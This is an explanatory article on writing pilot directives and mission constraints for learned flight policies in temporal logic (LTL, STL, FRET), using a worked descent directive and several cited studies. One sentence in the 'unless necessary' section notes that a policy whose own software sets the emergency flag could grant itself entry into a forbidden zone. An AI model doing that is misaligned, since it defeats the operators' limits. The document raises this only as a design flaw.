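# Temporal logic as a language for pilot and mission constraints on learned flight policies

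## Learned policies, pilot directives and temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what may not happen until something else has. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s to reason about programs, and roboticists later used it to specify missions. Researchers now also apply it to aircraft flown by a *learned policy*, a controller trained on recorded data or by trial and error to map observations to actions. They are interested in it because there is no obvious way to give a trained neural network an instruction such as "stay high until past the waypoint", which one pilot can give another and expect to be followed.

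DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base, with a pilot able to switch between human and AI control. A month later Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, described tests on another modified F-16. Engineers loaded a third party's autonomous agent into the aircraft and evaluated safety rules meant to keep such agents within limits set by operators. Neither account mentions temporal logic, but the second shows that operators need a way to set limits on an agent that somebody else built.

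A *directive* is something a pilot, operator or mission planner wants the aircraft to do or avoid. It becomes a *specification* once someone writes it as a temporal-logic formula. In one example, the descent directive, a pilot wants the aircraft to stay at or above 3,000 ft until it has passed waypoint B, never to enter zone Z, and to hold 140 knots, plus or minus 5 knots, from 60 to 120 seconds after passing B.

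### Why the reward is a poor place for "never"

Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) usually treats flight as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, such as positions, altitudes and speeds;
- a set of actions *A*, such as stick and throttle commands;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance of landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*;
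- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a number for each step;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy picks an action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected value of *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …, where *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*.

A penalty for time inside zone Z, the obvious way to keep such a policy out, sets an exchange rate between flight time and trespass that the pilot never specified. Suppose the policy loses 1 point for each second of flight and 3 more for each second inside Z. If cutting through Z takes 10 seconds inside it and saves a 40-second detour, the policy loses 30 points for trespassing but saves 40, so the best policy cuts through. Raising the penalty to 5 makes the best policy go around, but if a headwind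 then stretches the detour to 60 seconds, the best policy cuts through again.

A much larger penalty also has problems. If entering Z incurs a one-time penalty of 1,000 points, a route with a 1% chance of drifting into Z loses 10 points on average, so it still scores better than a risk-free route if it saves 11 seconds. With a discount of 0.99 per second, a penalty five minutes ahead is reduced to about 5% of its value. And if every route to the destination carries some small risk, a big enough penalty makes it best never to go. In a small deterministic problem, a large enough penalty does keep the best policy out of Z. But someone has to solve the problem to find out how large, and a pilot who reads "−1,000" in a settings file cannot tell whether it means "never".

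"Not until" fails for a different reason. Suppose the aircraft must overfly B before it descends. Two flights can reach the same position and speed at 2,800 ft, one after overflying B and the other after skirting it. The directive permits only the first descent, but a reward that depends only on position, altitude and speed is the same for both. The state must also record whether the aircraft has overflown B. An automaton, a small state machine built from the formula, can keep that record.

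Rewards remain a sensible home for fuel burn or smoothness, where a pilot really does want to trade one thing against another.

### Trajectories and labels

A specification applies to a *trajectory*, the sequence of states that an aircraft passes through in one run. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that a neural network inside a larger system typically has no specification of its own, even when the whole system has one. Specifying trajectories therefore suits learned policies, because people can write down where the aircraft may not go even though they can't write down what each weight in the network should do.

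*Atomic propositions*, which are basic true-or-false statements about one moment, connect flight data to logic. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) give "traffic light is green" as an example, and rule out "either green or red" because its truth depends on two simpler statements. A proposition can depend on a measurement, as in their self-driving car example, "speed at or below the reduced limit". A labelling function *L* maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. Three are enough for the descent directive: *high* (at or above 3,000 ft), *pastB* and *inZ*.

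Every later step depends on these labels. If the navigation system misplaces the edge of zone Z, a policy can satisfy the formula and still violate the airspace.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) concerns the order of events and has no clock. Its grammar is short. A formula φ is one of the following, where *p* is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | *p* | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | ◯φ | φ₁ U φ₂

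Here ¬ is "not" and ∨ is "or"; "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) follow from those two. The temporal operators have these meanings at a given step:

- *Next*, ◯φ: φ holds at the following step.
- *Until*, φ₁ U φ₂: φ₂ holds now or at some later step, and φ₁ holds at every step from now up to the one before it.
- *Eventually*, ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- *Always*, □φ: φ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, "never not φ".

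The table applies them to a made-up descent, sampled once a minute, that stays clear of Z. LTL is defined over infinite sequences, so we assume that the last step repeats forever. Karaman and Frazzoli, in *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic*, make the same assumption for missions that end with every vehicle on the ground.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
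| Clock (s) | 0 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| Altitude (ft) | 3,600 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Airspeed (kt) | 165 | 158 | 150 | 143 | 138 |
| Labels | *high* | *high* | *pastB* | *pastB* | *pastB* |
| ◯ *pastB* | false | true | true | true | true |
| □ ¬*inZ* | true | true | true | true | true |
| □ *high* | false | false | false | false | false |
| ◇ *high* | true | true | false | false | false |
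| *high* U *pastB* | true | true | true | true | true |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. This trajectory therefore satisfies "never in Z" and "high until past B", and violates "always high". The row for ◇ *high* turns false at step 2 because the operators cover only the present and the future, not the earlier steps where *high* was true.

At step 2, the first sample past B, the aircraft is already at 2,900 ft. The flight still satisfies the definition above, because *high* held at every earlier step. Karaman and Frazzoli use a slightly stricter "until", which requires both conditions to hold together at the handover, so the same flight fails. They note that the overlap lasts only an instant in continuous time, but with one sample a minute it determines whether the flight passes. Somebody has to choose between the two definitions, because a pilot's "until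 past B" doesn't specify which one applies.

"Until" also requires its second condition to become true eventually. If the aircraft holds 3,500 ft forever and never passes B, *high* U *pastB* is false. The *weak until*, written W, removes this requirement, so *high* W *pastB* means that either *high* always holds or *high* U *pastB* does.

### Signal temporal logic

The speed clause of the descent directive needs a clock and a measured quantity. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for this purpose, now known as signal temporal logic (STL). In a later overview, Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give this grammar:

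α ::= *p* | *x* ∘ *c*  and  φ ::= α | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂ | φ₁ S_I φ₂

The new piece *x* ∘ *c* compares a measured quantity *x* with a constant *c*, using <, ≤, =, ≥ or >. The subscript I is a time interval. φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂ is true at time *t* if φ₂ holds at some moment between *t*+*a* and *t*+*b*, and φ₁ holds at all times between *t* and that moment. This version is "strict", meaning that φ₁ need not hold at *t* itself. S is "since", the past-time counterpart of until. Timed versions of always and eventually follow as before. Metric temporal logic, a close relative, has the same time intervals but only true-or-false propositions; STL adds the numerical comparisons. These also allow us to compute a *robustness*, the numerical margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula.

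Writing *v* for airspeed, the speed requirement is □_[60,120](135 ≤ *v* ≤ 145). Evaluated at 120 seconds in the table, as the aircraft passes B, it covers the readings 143 and 138 and comes out true on those samples. Evaluated at time 0 it covers 158 and 150 and comes out false. So the clock has to start at the right event. Maler and Ničković add an operator ↑ for the moment at which a proposition becomes true, which gives

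□(↑*pastB* → □_[60,120](135 ≤ *v* ≤ 145)).

Without the arrow, the requirement would restart at every later moment because *pastB* stays true, so the aircraft would have to hold 140 knots for the rest of the flight.

STL describes continuous signals, but samples can miss brief changes, so a burst to 160 knots at 210 seconds would not appear in the table. Under Maler and Ničković's definitions, only recorded time counts, so if a test run stops 50 seconds after B, the speed window is empty. Over an empty window, "always" is true by default and "eventually" is false. A simulation that ends early, perhaps because the aircraft crashed, can therefore pass the speed clause.

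Neither logic can express some of the requirements pilots care about. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot for which it must always be *possible* to reach some location. LTL can't express this because it describes only what the robot does, not what it could do. The requirement needs a branching logic, which covers alternative futures. "Always keep a diversion airfield within reach" has the same form. An engineer can approximate it with a proposition such as "within gliding distance of an airfield", but the labelling must then determine whether the aircraft can reach one.

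### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call a requirement that nothing bad ever happens, such as "never enter Z", a *safety* property. A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "eventually pass B", is a *liveness* property. A finite recording can prove a breach of a safety property, because the breach happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. No finite recording can prove a breach of an untimed liveness property, since the aircraft might still pass B later. Adding a deadline makes a breach provable, so ◇_[0,600] *pastB* definitely fails if the aircraft has not passed B within ten minutes.

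Specifications need both safety and liveness. An aircraft parked on the ramp satisfies "never enter Z", and training that rewards only safety may well produce a policy that behaves similarly. The usual remedy is a *reach-avoid* specification, which combines a target to reach with a region to stay inside. "Until" already combines safety and liveness, since *high* U *pastB* is equivalent to (*high* W *pastB*) ∧ ◇ *pastB*, where the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

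Engineers and logicians use the word "safety" differently, which causes misunderstandings. Sogokon and colleagues observe that industrial safety requirements also include deadlines, stability and eventually reaching some state. For example, everyone on board would consider lowering the landing gear before touchdown a safety requirement, however a logician classifies it.

### From programs to missions

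Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into computer science to reason about programs that never halt. Classical proofs of correctness dealt with programs that take an input, finish and return an answer, whereas an operating system is meant to keep running. Pnueli reduced correctness to two ideas, invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (one situation guarantees a later one), and wrote "always" as G and "eventually" as F. The paper mentions robot-driving programs as systems that the framework would cover. It does not address time limits, such as a response within 10 seconds, and it has no "until" operator. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) added "until" because eventualities alone could not express fairness in answering requests. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, listed precedence properties,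 which use "until", alongside safety and liveness. The directive "not below 3,000 until past B" is a precedence property.

In 2008 Karaman and Frazzoli proposed LTL as a language in which an operator could specify missions for several uncrewed aircraft. They left out "next", which has no clear meaning when events fall at arbitrary clock times. "Do not service target 2 until target 1 is done" becomes (¬*p*₂) U *p*₁. Their main example is a rescue with three enemy groups, two missile sites and four vehicles, one of which represents a slow ground unit. Two of the vehicles may not attack the first group unless another vehicle has destroyed the missile site that protects it. A solver turned the formula into a plan in under two seconds. When they cut the ground unit's speed from 12 to 10 mph, the new plan used two aircraft in sequence instead of the ground unit alone, with no change to the operator's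 formula.

They call the language very natural for operators, but they did not test it with any, and their own formula gives some reason to doubt the claim. The text bars vehicle 2 from attacking either missile site, but the printed formula bars it from the second site twice and omits the first. A similar error affects vehicle 3 and one of the enemy groups. These are probably typing errors, and none of the published plans includes an attack that the text forbids. But a planner follows only the formula, so such errors could allow one.

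A year later, in *Specification and Planning of UAV Missions*, Karaman, Rasmussen and colleagues raised the other worry, which was computation. They described LTL and metric temporal logic as very expressive but generally demanding to compute with. They chose a less expressive language that guaranteed a workable plan in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows manageably with the size of the mission.

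### Before training, before a flight, during a flight

In Karaman and Frazzoli's work, the operator writes the mission before take-off, and a planner solves it from scratch. The timing of the specification matters more with a learned policy, because training takes a long time and the trained policy is hard to edit.

Some constraints, such as a minimum airspeed, are known before training and hold on every flight. Engineers can build these into training through a reward or an automaton that tracks progress. The policy then needs no extra components in flight, but changing a constraint requires more training, and training does not guarantee that the policy will always comply.

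Other constraints, such as the day's waypoints and closed airspace, arrive before a particular flight. The policy already exists by then, but there may be minutes or hours left, which is enough for *synthesis*, the direct computation of a route or controller from the formula and a model of the aircraft. The policy can still be used to fly the individual legs. The alternative is to train a policy from the start to accept a formula as an input.

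If a controller closes a sector or the pilot changes their mind about B during a flight, there may be only seconds to respond. A policy that accepts formulas can be given a new one. A *monitor*, a program that evaluates the formula as the aircraft flies, can raise an alarm, and a *shield* can replace an action that would break the specification. Otherwise, the pilot has the switch in the F-16's cockpit.

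The descent directive could combine all of these. The 3,000 ft floor might be a standing rule, zone Z might come with the morning's notices, and the 140 knots might come over the radio ten miles from B.

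## Turning a directive into a formula

To write the pilot's descent directive as a formula, an engineer has to choose propositions, thresholds, operators and time bounds, and each choice settles something the pilot left open. From here on, formulas use G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "next" in place of □, ◇ and ◯, as many papers do.

### The descent directive, step by step

The formula uses three propositions. *h* is true while the aircraft is at or above 3,000 ft, *z* is true while it is inside zone Z, and *b* is true only at the moment it passes B. *b* replaces the earlier ↑*pastB*, which marked the moment when the lasting label *pastB* became true. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) needed both lasting and momentary propositions to write the obligations of pilots and controllers as formulas in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*.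 The proposition for a clearance stays true until the crew has used it or the controller revokes it, while the one for a spoken instruction is true only at the instant of the call.

A momentary proposition is easy to miss. A recorder that samples once a second will almost never take a sample exactly when the aircraft is at B, so the labelling program has to compare consecutive samples and set *b* when the aircraft has crossed a line from one to the next. The obvious line runs through B at right angles to the inbound track. The directive gives no limit on how far to the side of B the aircraft can be when it crosses, though a hundred metres surely counts as passing B and ten miles surely doesn't.

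The pilot supplied the thresholds, but the engineer still has to decide which measurements they refer to. An altitude of 3,000 ft above sea level is only 2,200 ft above ground that lies at 800 ft, and 140 knots through the air is 120 knots over the ground in a 20-knot headwind. A pilot would normally mean the readings on the altimeter and the airspeed indicator, so *V* here is indicated airspeed, though a simulator may log something else. Zone Z has a boundary on a chart, and an engineer concerned about navigation error can enlarge *z* by half a mile without changing the formula.

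The altitude floor becomes *h* U *b*, where U is the strong until, which requires the aircraft to pass B. Luvini and colleagues use the weak until for rules such as "no landing before a landing clearance", because a flight that never lands hasn't broken the rule. With the weak until here, an aircraft that circled at 4,000 ft, outside Z and nowhere near B, would satisfy the whole directive, because the speed clause applies only after *b*. The strong until rules this out, but it also counts a legitimate diversion as a violation if a controller sends the aircraft elsewhere before it passes B.

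The zone clause is G¬*z*. The speed clause needs time bounds, here from 60 to 120 seconds after *b*. It doesn't restrict speed during the first minute, presumably while the aircraft slows down, or after the second minute. The pilot chose these times, but often nobody has specified any. Luvini and colleagues found that the international rules say what pilots and controllers must do but mostly not how soon. The exception was a five-second limit for responding to a collision-avoidance advisory. They chose other limits themselves, such as 30 seconds for a pilot to read back an instruction, and point to statistics on pilot response times as a guide.

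Together the clauses give

(*h* U *b*) ∧ G¬*z* ∧ G(*b* → G[60,120](|*V* − 140| ≤ 5)).

This formula does not require the aircraft to descend, so an aircraft that stays at 3,600 ft for the rest of the flight satisfies every clause. A pilot would take the descent for granted, but an engineer has to add a clause such as G(*b* → F[0,300] ¬*h*), which means "below 3,000 ft within five minutes of passing B". Also, if the aircraft circles back over B, the speed clause starts again but the floor does not.

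### Patterns for uncrewed missions

Many missions repeat the same few patterns, so an engineer can often fill in a template. *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) lists ten such patterns. In its scenario, one operator uses several uncrewed aircraft to watch a road network while keeping them out of restricted zones. In the patterns, *p*, *q* and *r* stand for any propositions, usually "an aircraft is at this waypoint".

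| Pattern | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G¬*p* | never *p* |
| Reachability | F*p* | get to *p* |
| Coverage | F*p* ∧ F*q* ∧ F*r* | visit all three, in any order |
| Recurrent coverage | GF*p* ∧ GF*q* ∧ GF*r* | keep returning to all three |
| Sequencing | F(*p* ∧ F(*q* ∧ F*r*)) | visit *p*, later *q*, later *r* |
| Avoidance | ¬*q* U *p* | stay out of *q* until reaching *p* |
| Avoidance with reachability | (¬*q* U *p*) ∧ F*q* | the same, and also get to *q* |
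| Sequencing with avoidance | (¬*q* U *p*) ∧ (¬*r* U *q*) ∧ F*r* | no early visits to *q* or *r* |
| Previously | X⁻¹*p* | *p* held one step ago |
| Never after | G(*p* → XG¬*q*) | after *p*, never *q* |

The altitude floor in the descent directive is an avoidance pattern, with "below 3,000 ft" as *q* and passing B as *p*. The zone clause is a safety pattern. The speed clause fits none of the patterns because LTL has no clock. Humphrey and colleagues expected missions with hard timing constraints to need other languages.

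The sequencing pattern can allow an order the operator didn't intend. An operator who wants waypoints 1, 2 and 3 in that order might write F(*w*₁ ∧ F(*w*₂ ∧ F*w*₃)). If the aircraft visits *w*₂, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the formula is true because the last three stops are in the required order. The formula doesn't forbid any visits, so the earlier stop at waypoint 2 doesn't violate it. That stop may be harmless on a photography run, but not if the aircraft goes to waypoint 1 to find out whether waypoint 2 is safe to approach.

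The stricter version is (¬*w*₂ U *w*₁) ∧ (¬*w*₃ U *w*₂) ∧ F*w*₃. Its first part rules out any visit to waypoint 2 before waypoint 1, so the flight above fails at its first waypoint. A flight that visits 1, 2 and 3 in order still passes.

The repair does not fully work with several aircraft. Humphrey and colleagues let *w*₁ mean that any aircraft is at waypoint 1. If three aircraft reach the three waypoints simultaneously, they satisfy both versions of the formula, because F includes the present moment and "until" no longer requires its first condition once the second is true.

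Neither version stops an aircraft from returning to a waypoint. To prevent this, the operator can add a "never after" formula, G(*w*₁ → XG¬*w*₁). Each step in the model lasts 60 seconds, so an aircraft that loiters over waypoint 1 for two steps breaks the rule.

"Until" causes a stranger problem in another of their examples. Four aircraft at the same altitude have to reach one waypoint at the same time from four directions, and no two may share a position until they do. When they arrive, all four occupy the same point on the map, and the separation requirement no longer applies. Whether they collide depends on how much airspace a "point" covers.

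People who program ground robots fall into the same sequencing trap. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, use the instruction to visit the kitchen and the office, which may or may not imply an order. If it does, the plain formula still lets the robot enter the office first. They distinguish three patterns:

- a sequenced visit, which is the plain formula;
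- an ordered visit, which forbids reaching a later place before an earlier one;
- a strict ordered visit, which also forbids repeating a place before moving on to the next.

Their 22 patterns cover 1,154 of the 1,251 formal specifications they collected, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still takes templates from their list. However, they found that most of the 441 mission requirements they examined in ordinary language were ambiguous. A catalogue can supply a correct formula for each kind of order, but someone still has to ask the operator which kind they meant.

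### A landing specification meets two real landings

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the more detailed flight specifications. It sets five bounds on the final approach, based on material from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and on pilots' experience. The table works out some of them at 800 m from the runway threshold, where the paper's tests begin.

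| Quantity | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1.3 times stall speed, minus 5 or plus 10 knots | 65 to 80 knots if the target is 70 |
| Sideways speed | within 3 knots of zero | |
| Descent rate | no climbing, and at most twice the rate of a 3° path | 0 to about 740 ft per minute at 70 knots |
| Distance from the runway's centreline | inside a wedge, 2° to either side, that narrows to a point 10,000 ft beyond the threshold | up to 134 m at 800 m out |
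| Height | between lines of 2.3° and 3.7° | about 105 to 300 ft at 800 m out |

Writing Φ₁ to Φ₅ for the bounds, the specification is

(Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ ∧ Φ₃ ∧ Φ₄ ∧ Φ₅) U (height ≤ 15 ft).

All five must hold until the aircraft descends to 15 ft, where the pilot starts to raise the nose for touchdown. Shoouri and colleagues call the formula LTL in one place and STL in another. By the definitions used here, it is STL without time intervals, since every bound compares a measurement with a number.

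Some of the bounds are looser than they look. At the runway threshold, the wedge is 106 m wide on each side, so an aircraft can satisfy it while flying well to the side of the runway. The lower height line meets the ground at the threshold, so the aircraft can sink to 15 ft about 370 ft before the runway without breaking any height rule.

Shoouri and colleagues then checked their specifications against two real flights. One was a CRJ-900 regional jet's flight from Washington to New York, with data from the tracking website FlightRadar24. The other was a flight over Ann Arbor in a Cessna 172 piloted by co-author Isabelle Gallagher. Both flights broke the forward-speed bound, and the jet also broke the height bound at the very end of its approach. They satisfied all the other constraints.

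They suggest that imperfect sensors may have added noise to the data, but wind seems at least as likely a cause. Their model assumes still air, where airspeed and ground speed are equal, but tracking websites usually publish ground speed. In a 10-knot headwind, a jet flying at exactly the right airspeed would appear 10 knots too slow, enough to break the bound.

Shoouri and colleagues also call their numbers rough estimates. Their speed band matches the one the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* gives for a typical piston aircraft, a category that includes the Cessna but not the jet. Other sources set different limits. *Flying* magazine lists criteria that allow speeds from the reference landing speed to 20 knots above it, while *On Instruments: Riding the Rails*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, allows up to 10 knots above and nothing below. An approach flown 15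 knots fast would meet the criteria in *Flying* but not AOPA's, and one flown 3 knots slow would meet only Shoouri and colleagues'.

The last explanation, that pilots do not have to follow the numbers exactly, is the most fundamental. The FAA handbook tells pilots to concentrate on what makes an approach stable and not to insist on meeting every criterion. The "until" operator turns that advice into a rule that a single stray reading can break. The handbook also tells pilots to abandon an unstable approach and climb away, but a pilot who does so violates the formula because the aircraft climbs and doesn't reach 15 ft on that approach.

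Two flights are too few to establish which explanation is right, but they do show that a learned policy's violation count means little on its own. If competent pilots break the same bound, a policy that occasionally breaks it may be flying normally.

The study's main purpose was *falsification*, a search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. The system was a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a twin-engine piston aircraft. A neural network located the runway in camera images, other vision software calculated the aircraft's position, and conventional rather than learned controllers flew the approach. No test included wind. When the approach started on the glide path, the search found no violations. The researchers then shifted the starting point by up to 10 m. With perfect position data, the aircraft coped with offsets of about 6 to 7 m sideways and 8 to 9 m vertically.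 With the camera, the limits fell to about 4 to 6 m sideways and 6 to 7 m vertically.

Most violations concerned sideways speed or descent rate. The simulated aircraft rarely broke the forward-speed bound, which Shoouri and colleagues describe as loose, but it is the one both human crews broke. Controlling forward speed is much easier for an automatic throttle in still air than for a pilot on a real approach, so passing this test in the simulator is weak evidence of passing it in real flight.

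### Which logic a real document needs

Only one clause of the descent directive needed STL. Bögli, Rohani and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements*, looked at how often a real aerospace document needs it. They chose SpaceWire, a European Space Agency standard for data links on board spacecraft, and extracted 89 requirements about behaviour over time. A logician then wrote each one in the simplest logic that fitted it naturally:

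- 32 were invariants, with a single "always" around a condition about one moment;
- 39 needed the other operators of LTL;
- 15 needed bounded time intervals, as in metric temporal logic;
- 3 needed STL.

LTL can express 86 of the 89 requirements, though a time limit can turn into a long, hard-to-read chain of "next" operators. The three exceptions concern signal rates. One requires a port to run at 10 megabits per second, plus or minus 1, until someone sets another rate. Holding a speed of 140 knots, plus or minus 5, is the same kind of condition.

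*Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share for software that points a satellite at the Sun. Experts translated 76 of 79 requirements into LTL, and the other three were summaries with no temporal content. But some of the formulas relied on timers in the software to measure durations. For example, "Angular rates below 0.15° per second continuously for 44.8 seconds" became a comparison between a counter variable and 44.8.

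The same method works for the descent directive. A timer starts at B, *k* is true while the timer reads between 60 and 120 seconds, and *s* is true while the speed is within 5 knots of 140. The speed clause then becomes plain LTL, G(*k* → *s*). This makes the formula easier to process, but it moves part of the meaning into labelling code that a pilot will never read. Mistakes in that code are easy to make. Ma and colleagues, for example, print their counter condition as "more than 44.8" in one place and "at most 44.8" in another.

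A formula's meaning can depend on whether a proposition stays true or is true only for a moment, as an example from SpaceWire shows. A link may not send data until it has received a go-ahead token from the other end, which Bögli and colleagues write as G(¬*send* U *received*). The formula works if *received* stays true once a token has arrived. If *received* is true only at the moment of arrival, the outer G renews the ban at the next step and requires another token, and this repeats forever. The descent directive uses a momentary *b*, so an engineer who wrote G(*h* U *b*) out of habit would reimpose the 3,000 ft floor immediately after B, and the aircraft could go below it only at the instants when it passed B.

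Flight directives probably need STL more often than these counts suggest. SpaceWire is a communication protocol, and Bögli and colleagues left out performance requirements such as the voltages a receiver must tolerate. Pilots, by contrast, talk in altitudes, speeds and distances, and all five landing bounds are numerical.

### Priorities, tolerances and "unless necessary"

Joining clauses with ∧ ranks them equally. Suppose traffic forces a choice between descending to 2,900 ft before B and crossing a corner of zone Z. Either choice violates the formula, which provides no basis for preferring one to the other.

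A *rulebook* adds the missing ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines each rule as a function that gives a trajectory a number, zero or more, for how badly it violates the rule, and ranks the rules separately. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one. If the zone outranks the floor, dipping to 2,900 ft is better than entering Z. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, combines such a ranking with STL and weights each rule by 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Three rules in strict order get weights of 4, 2 and 1, so the top rule outweighs the other two together. The pilot or operator still has to supply the ranking, which a spoken directive seldom includes.

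In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. During the final minute, the collision-avoidance system on one aircraft issued an advisory to climb while the controller's instruction to descend still stood. No trajectory could satisfy a specification that required obeying both the controller and the advisory. International procedures give the advisory precedence, and Luvini and colleagues write that precedence into individual formulas. While an advisory is active, the controller may not order an immediate descent. After an advisory to climb, the aircraft may not descend within a set time unless a later advisory reverses the first. This works for a conflict that people already understand well, but a set of ten rules has 45 pairs to check for conflicts.

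Tolerances pose a different problem. The speed clause is equally false whether the aircraft touches 145.1 knots for a tenth of a second or flies the whole minute at 170. A pilot who asks for "140, give or take" would hardly notice the first. STL can express some leeway with G[60,120] F[0,5](|*V* − 140| ≤ 5). This means that, from any moment in the window, the speed is back inside the band within five seconds, so brief excursions no longer violate the clause. But someone has to choose the five seconds, and the formula is harder to read. Robustness helps by measuring how far outside the band the aircraft went, but someone still has to decide how far is too far. Bögli and colleagues mention fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, as possible future work.

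"Unless" is easy to formalize when a definite condition follows it. Ma and colleagues use the template "shall maintain *state* unless *condition*" for cases such as an alarm that stays active unless someone disables the system. "Unless necessary" is much harder to formalize. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, points out that some traffic rules are not absolute, since a driver may have to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. Some early work therefore used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, in which a driver can sometimes be justified in breaking a rule.

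In temporal logic, an engineer can add a proposition *e* for "emergency" and replace G¬*z* with G(*z* → *e*), so that the aircraft may be inside Z only during an emergency. The formula is now correct, but someone or something has to judge when *e* is true. If the policy's own software sets *e*, it can permit its own entry into Z by setting *e* to true. If the pilot sets it, the pilot has to recognise the emergency and react before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

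## Tools that help pilots and engineers write specifications

Pilots and engineers don't have to write temporal logic by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates restricted English into formulas, Fly-by-Logic translates missions planned on screen, and language models translate ordinary sentences. With all of these tools, users still have to check that the formula means what they intended.

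### FRET's restricted English

FRET is an open-source tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Its language, FRETISH, reads like ordinary English, but every sentence is built from the same few fields. Most of the table's examples come from a NASA tutorial, Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*.

| Field | What the author decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the modes of operation in which the requirement applies | "in landing mode"; if omitted, the whole run |
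| Condition | what triggers the requirement | "upon *X*", "if *X*" |
| Component (mandatory) | which part of the system must comply | "the autopilot shall" |
| Timing | when the response must hold | "immediately", "always", "within 2 ticks", "until *X*"; if omitted, "eventually" |
| Response (mandatory) | what must be true | "satisfy *is_stable*" |

The classic version of FRET has eight kinds of scope, two condition options (present or absent) and ten kinds of timing, for 160 combinations. NASA's researchers generated a formula for each combination in advance, so the tool looks up the right one and fills in the names. "The autopilot shall always satisfy *R*" becomes G*R*. A sentence with a mode, a trigger and "always" is only slightly longer, but its formula fills about a dozen printed lines.

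Few people could write such a formula correctly by hand, and even specialists make mistakes. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues extended FRET to cover probabilities. Their automated tests caught an error in their own formulas, which imposed no constraint if a mode never ended.

In *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe a tool that gives users the formula for a requirement, an explanation in English, and a diagram that marks when the response must hold. Users can also switch each proposition on or off along a timeline in a simulator to see whether the requirement holds.

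Most of the descent directive fits into three sentences:

- Aircraft shall until *passB* satisfy *high*.
- Aircraft shall eventually satisfy *passB*.
- Aircraft shall never satisfy *inZ*.

The second sentence is necessary because FRET uses the weak "until". Leaving the timing out of the first sentence would be a bad mistake, because "Aircraft shall satisfy *high*" requires only that the aircraft is at or above 3,000 ft at some point.

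The speed clause has no direct equivalent because a FRETISH time window has to start at zero, as Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues explain. Writing "for 120 seconds" would therefore apply the speed limit from the moment the aircraft passes B. An author can instead define a mode, *speedWindow*, that other software switches on 60 seconds after B and off at 120, and write "in *speedWindow* mode Aircraft shall always satisfy *speedOK*", but the specification then no longer contains the two times.

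### The pull-up requirement

The NASA tutorial opens with a requirement for an autopilot that must keep an aircraft safe near obstacles, taken from ten flight-control problems that Lockheed Martin published with requirements in plain English. The requirement begins "Exceeding sensor limits shall latch an autopilot pullup", and its conditions are that the pilot is not in control and the system is supported and has no failures. Mavridou asks whether the requirement applies whenever these conditions hold or only at the moment they become true.

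Let *c* stand for all the conditions together and *p* for the pull-up. Suppose *c* holds for three seconds, sampled once a second. In run A the autopilot pulls up only in the first second. In run B it pulls up for all three and then stops.

| Reading | FRETISH | LTL | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever *c* holds | Autopilot shall always satisfy *c* => *p* | G(*c* → *p*) | violated | satisfied |
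| When *c* becomes true | upon *c* Autopilot shall immediately satisfy *p* | (*c* → *p*) ∧ G((¬*c* ∧ X*c*) → X*p*) | satisfied | satisfied |
| From then on | upon *c* Autopilot shall always satisfy *p* | G(*c* → G*p*) | violated | violated |

The last reading comes from the word "latch", which suggests that the pull-up stays on. Read literally, "latch" means that the pull-up stays on forever, even after the pilot takes control. "Upon *c* Autopilot shall until *standby* satisfy *p*" would end the pull-up when the pilot takes over, but the original sentence does not mention a release.

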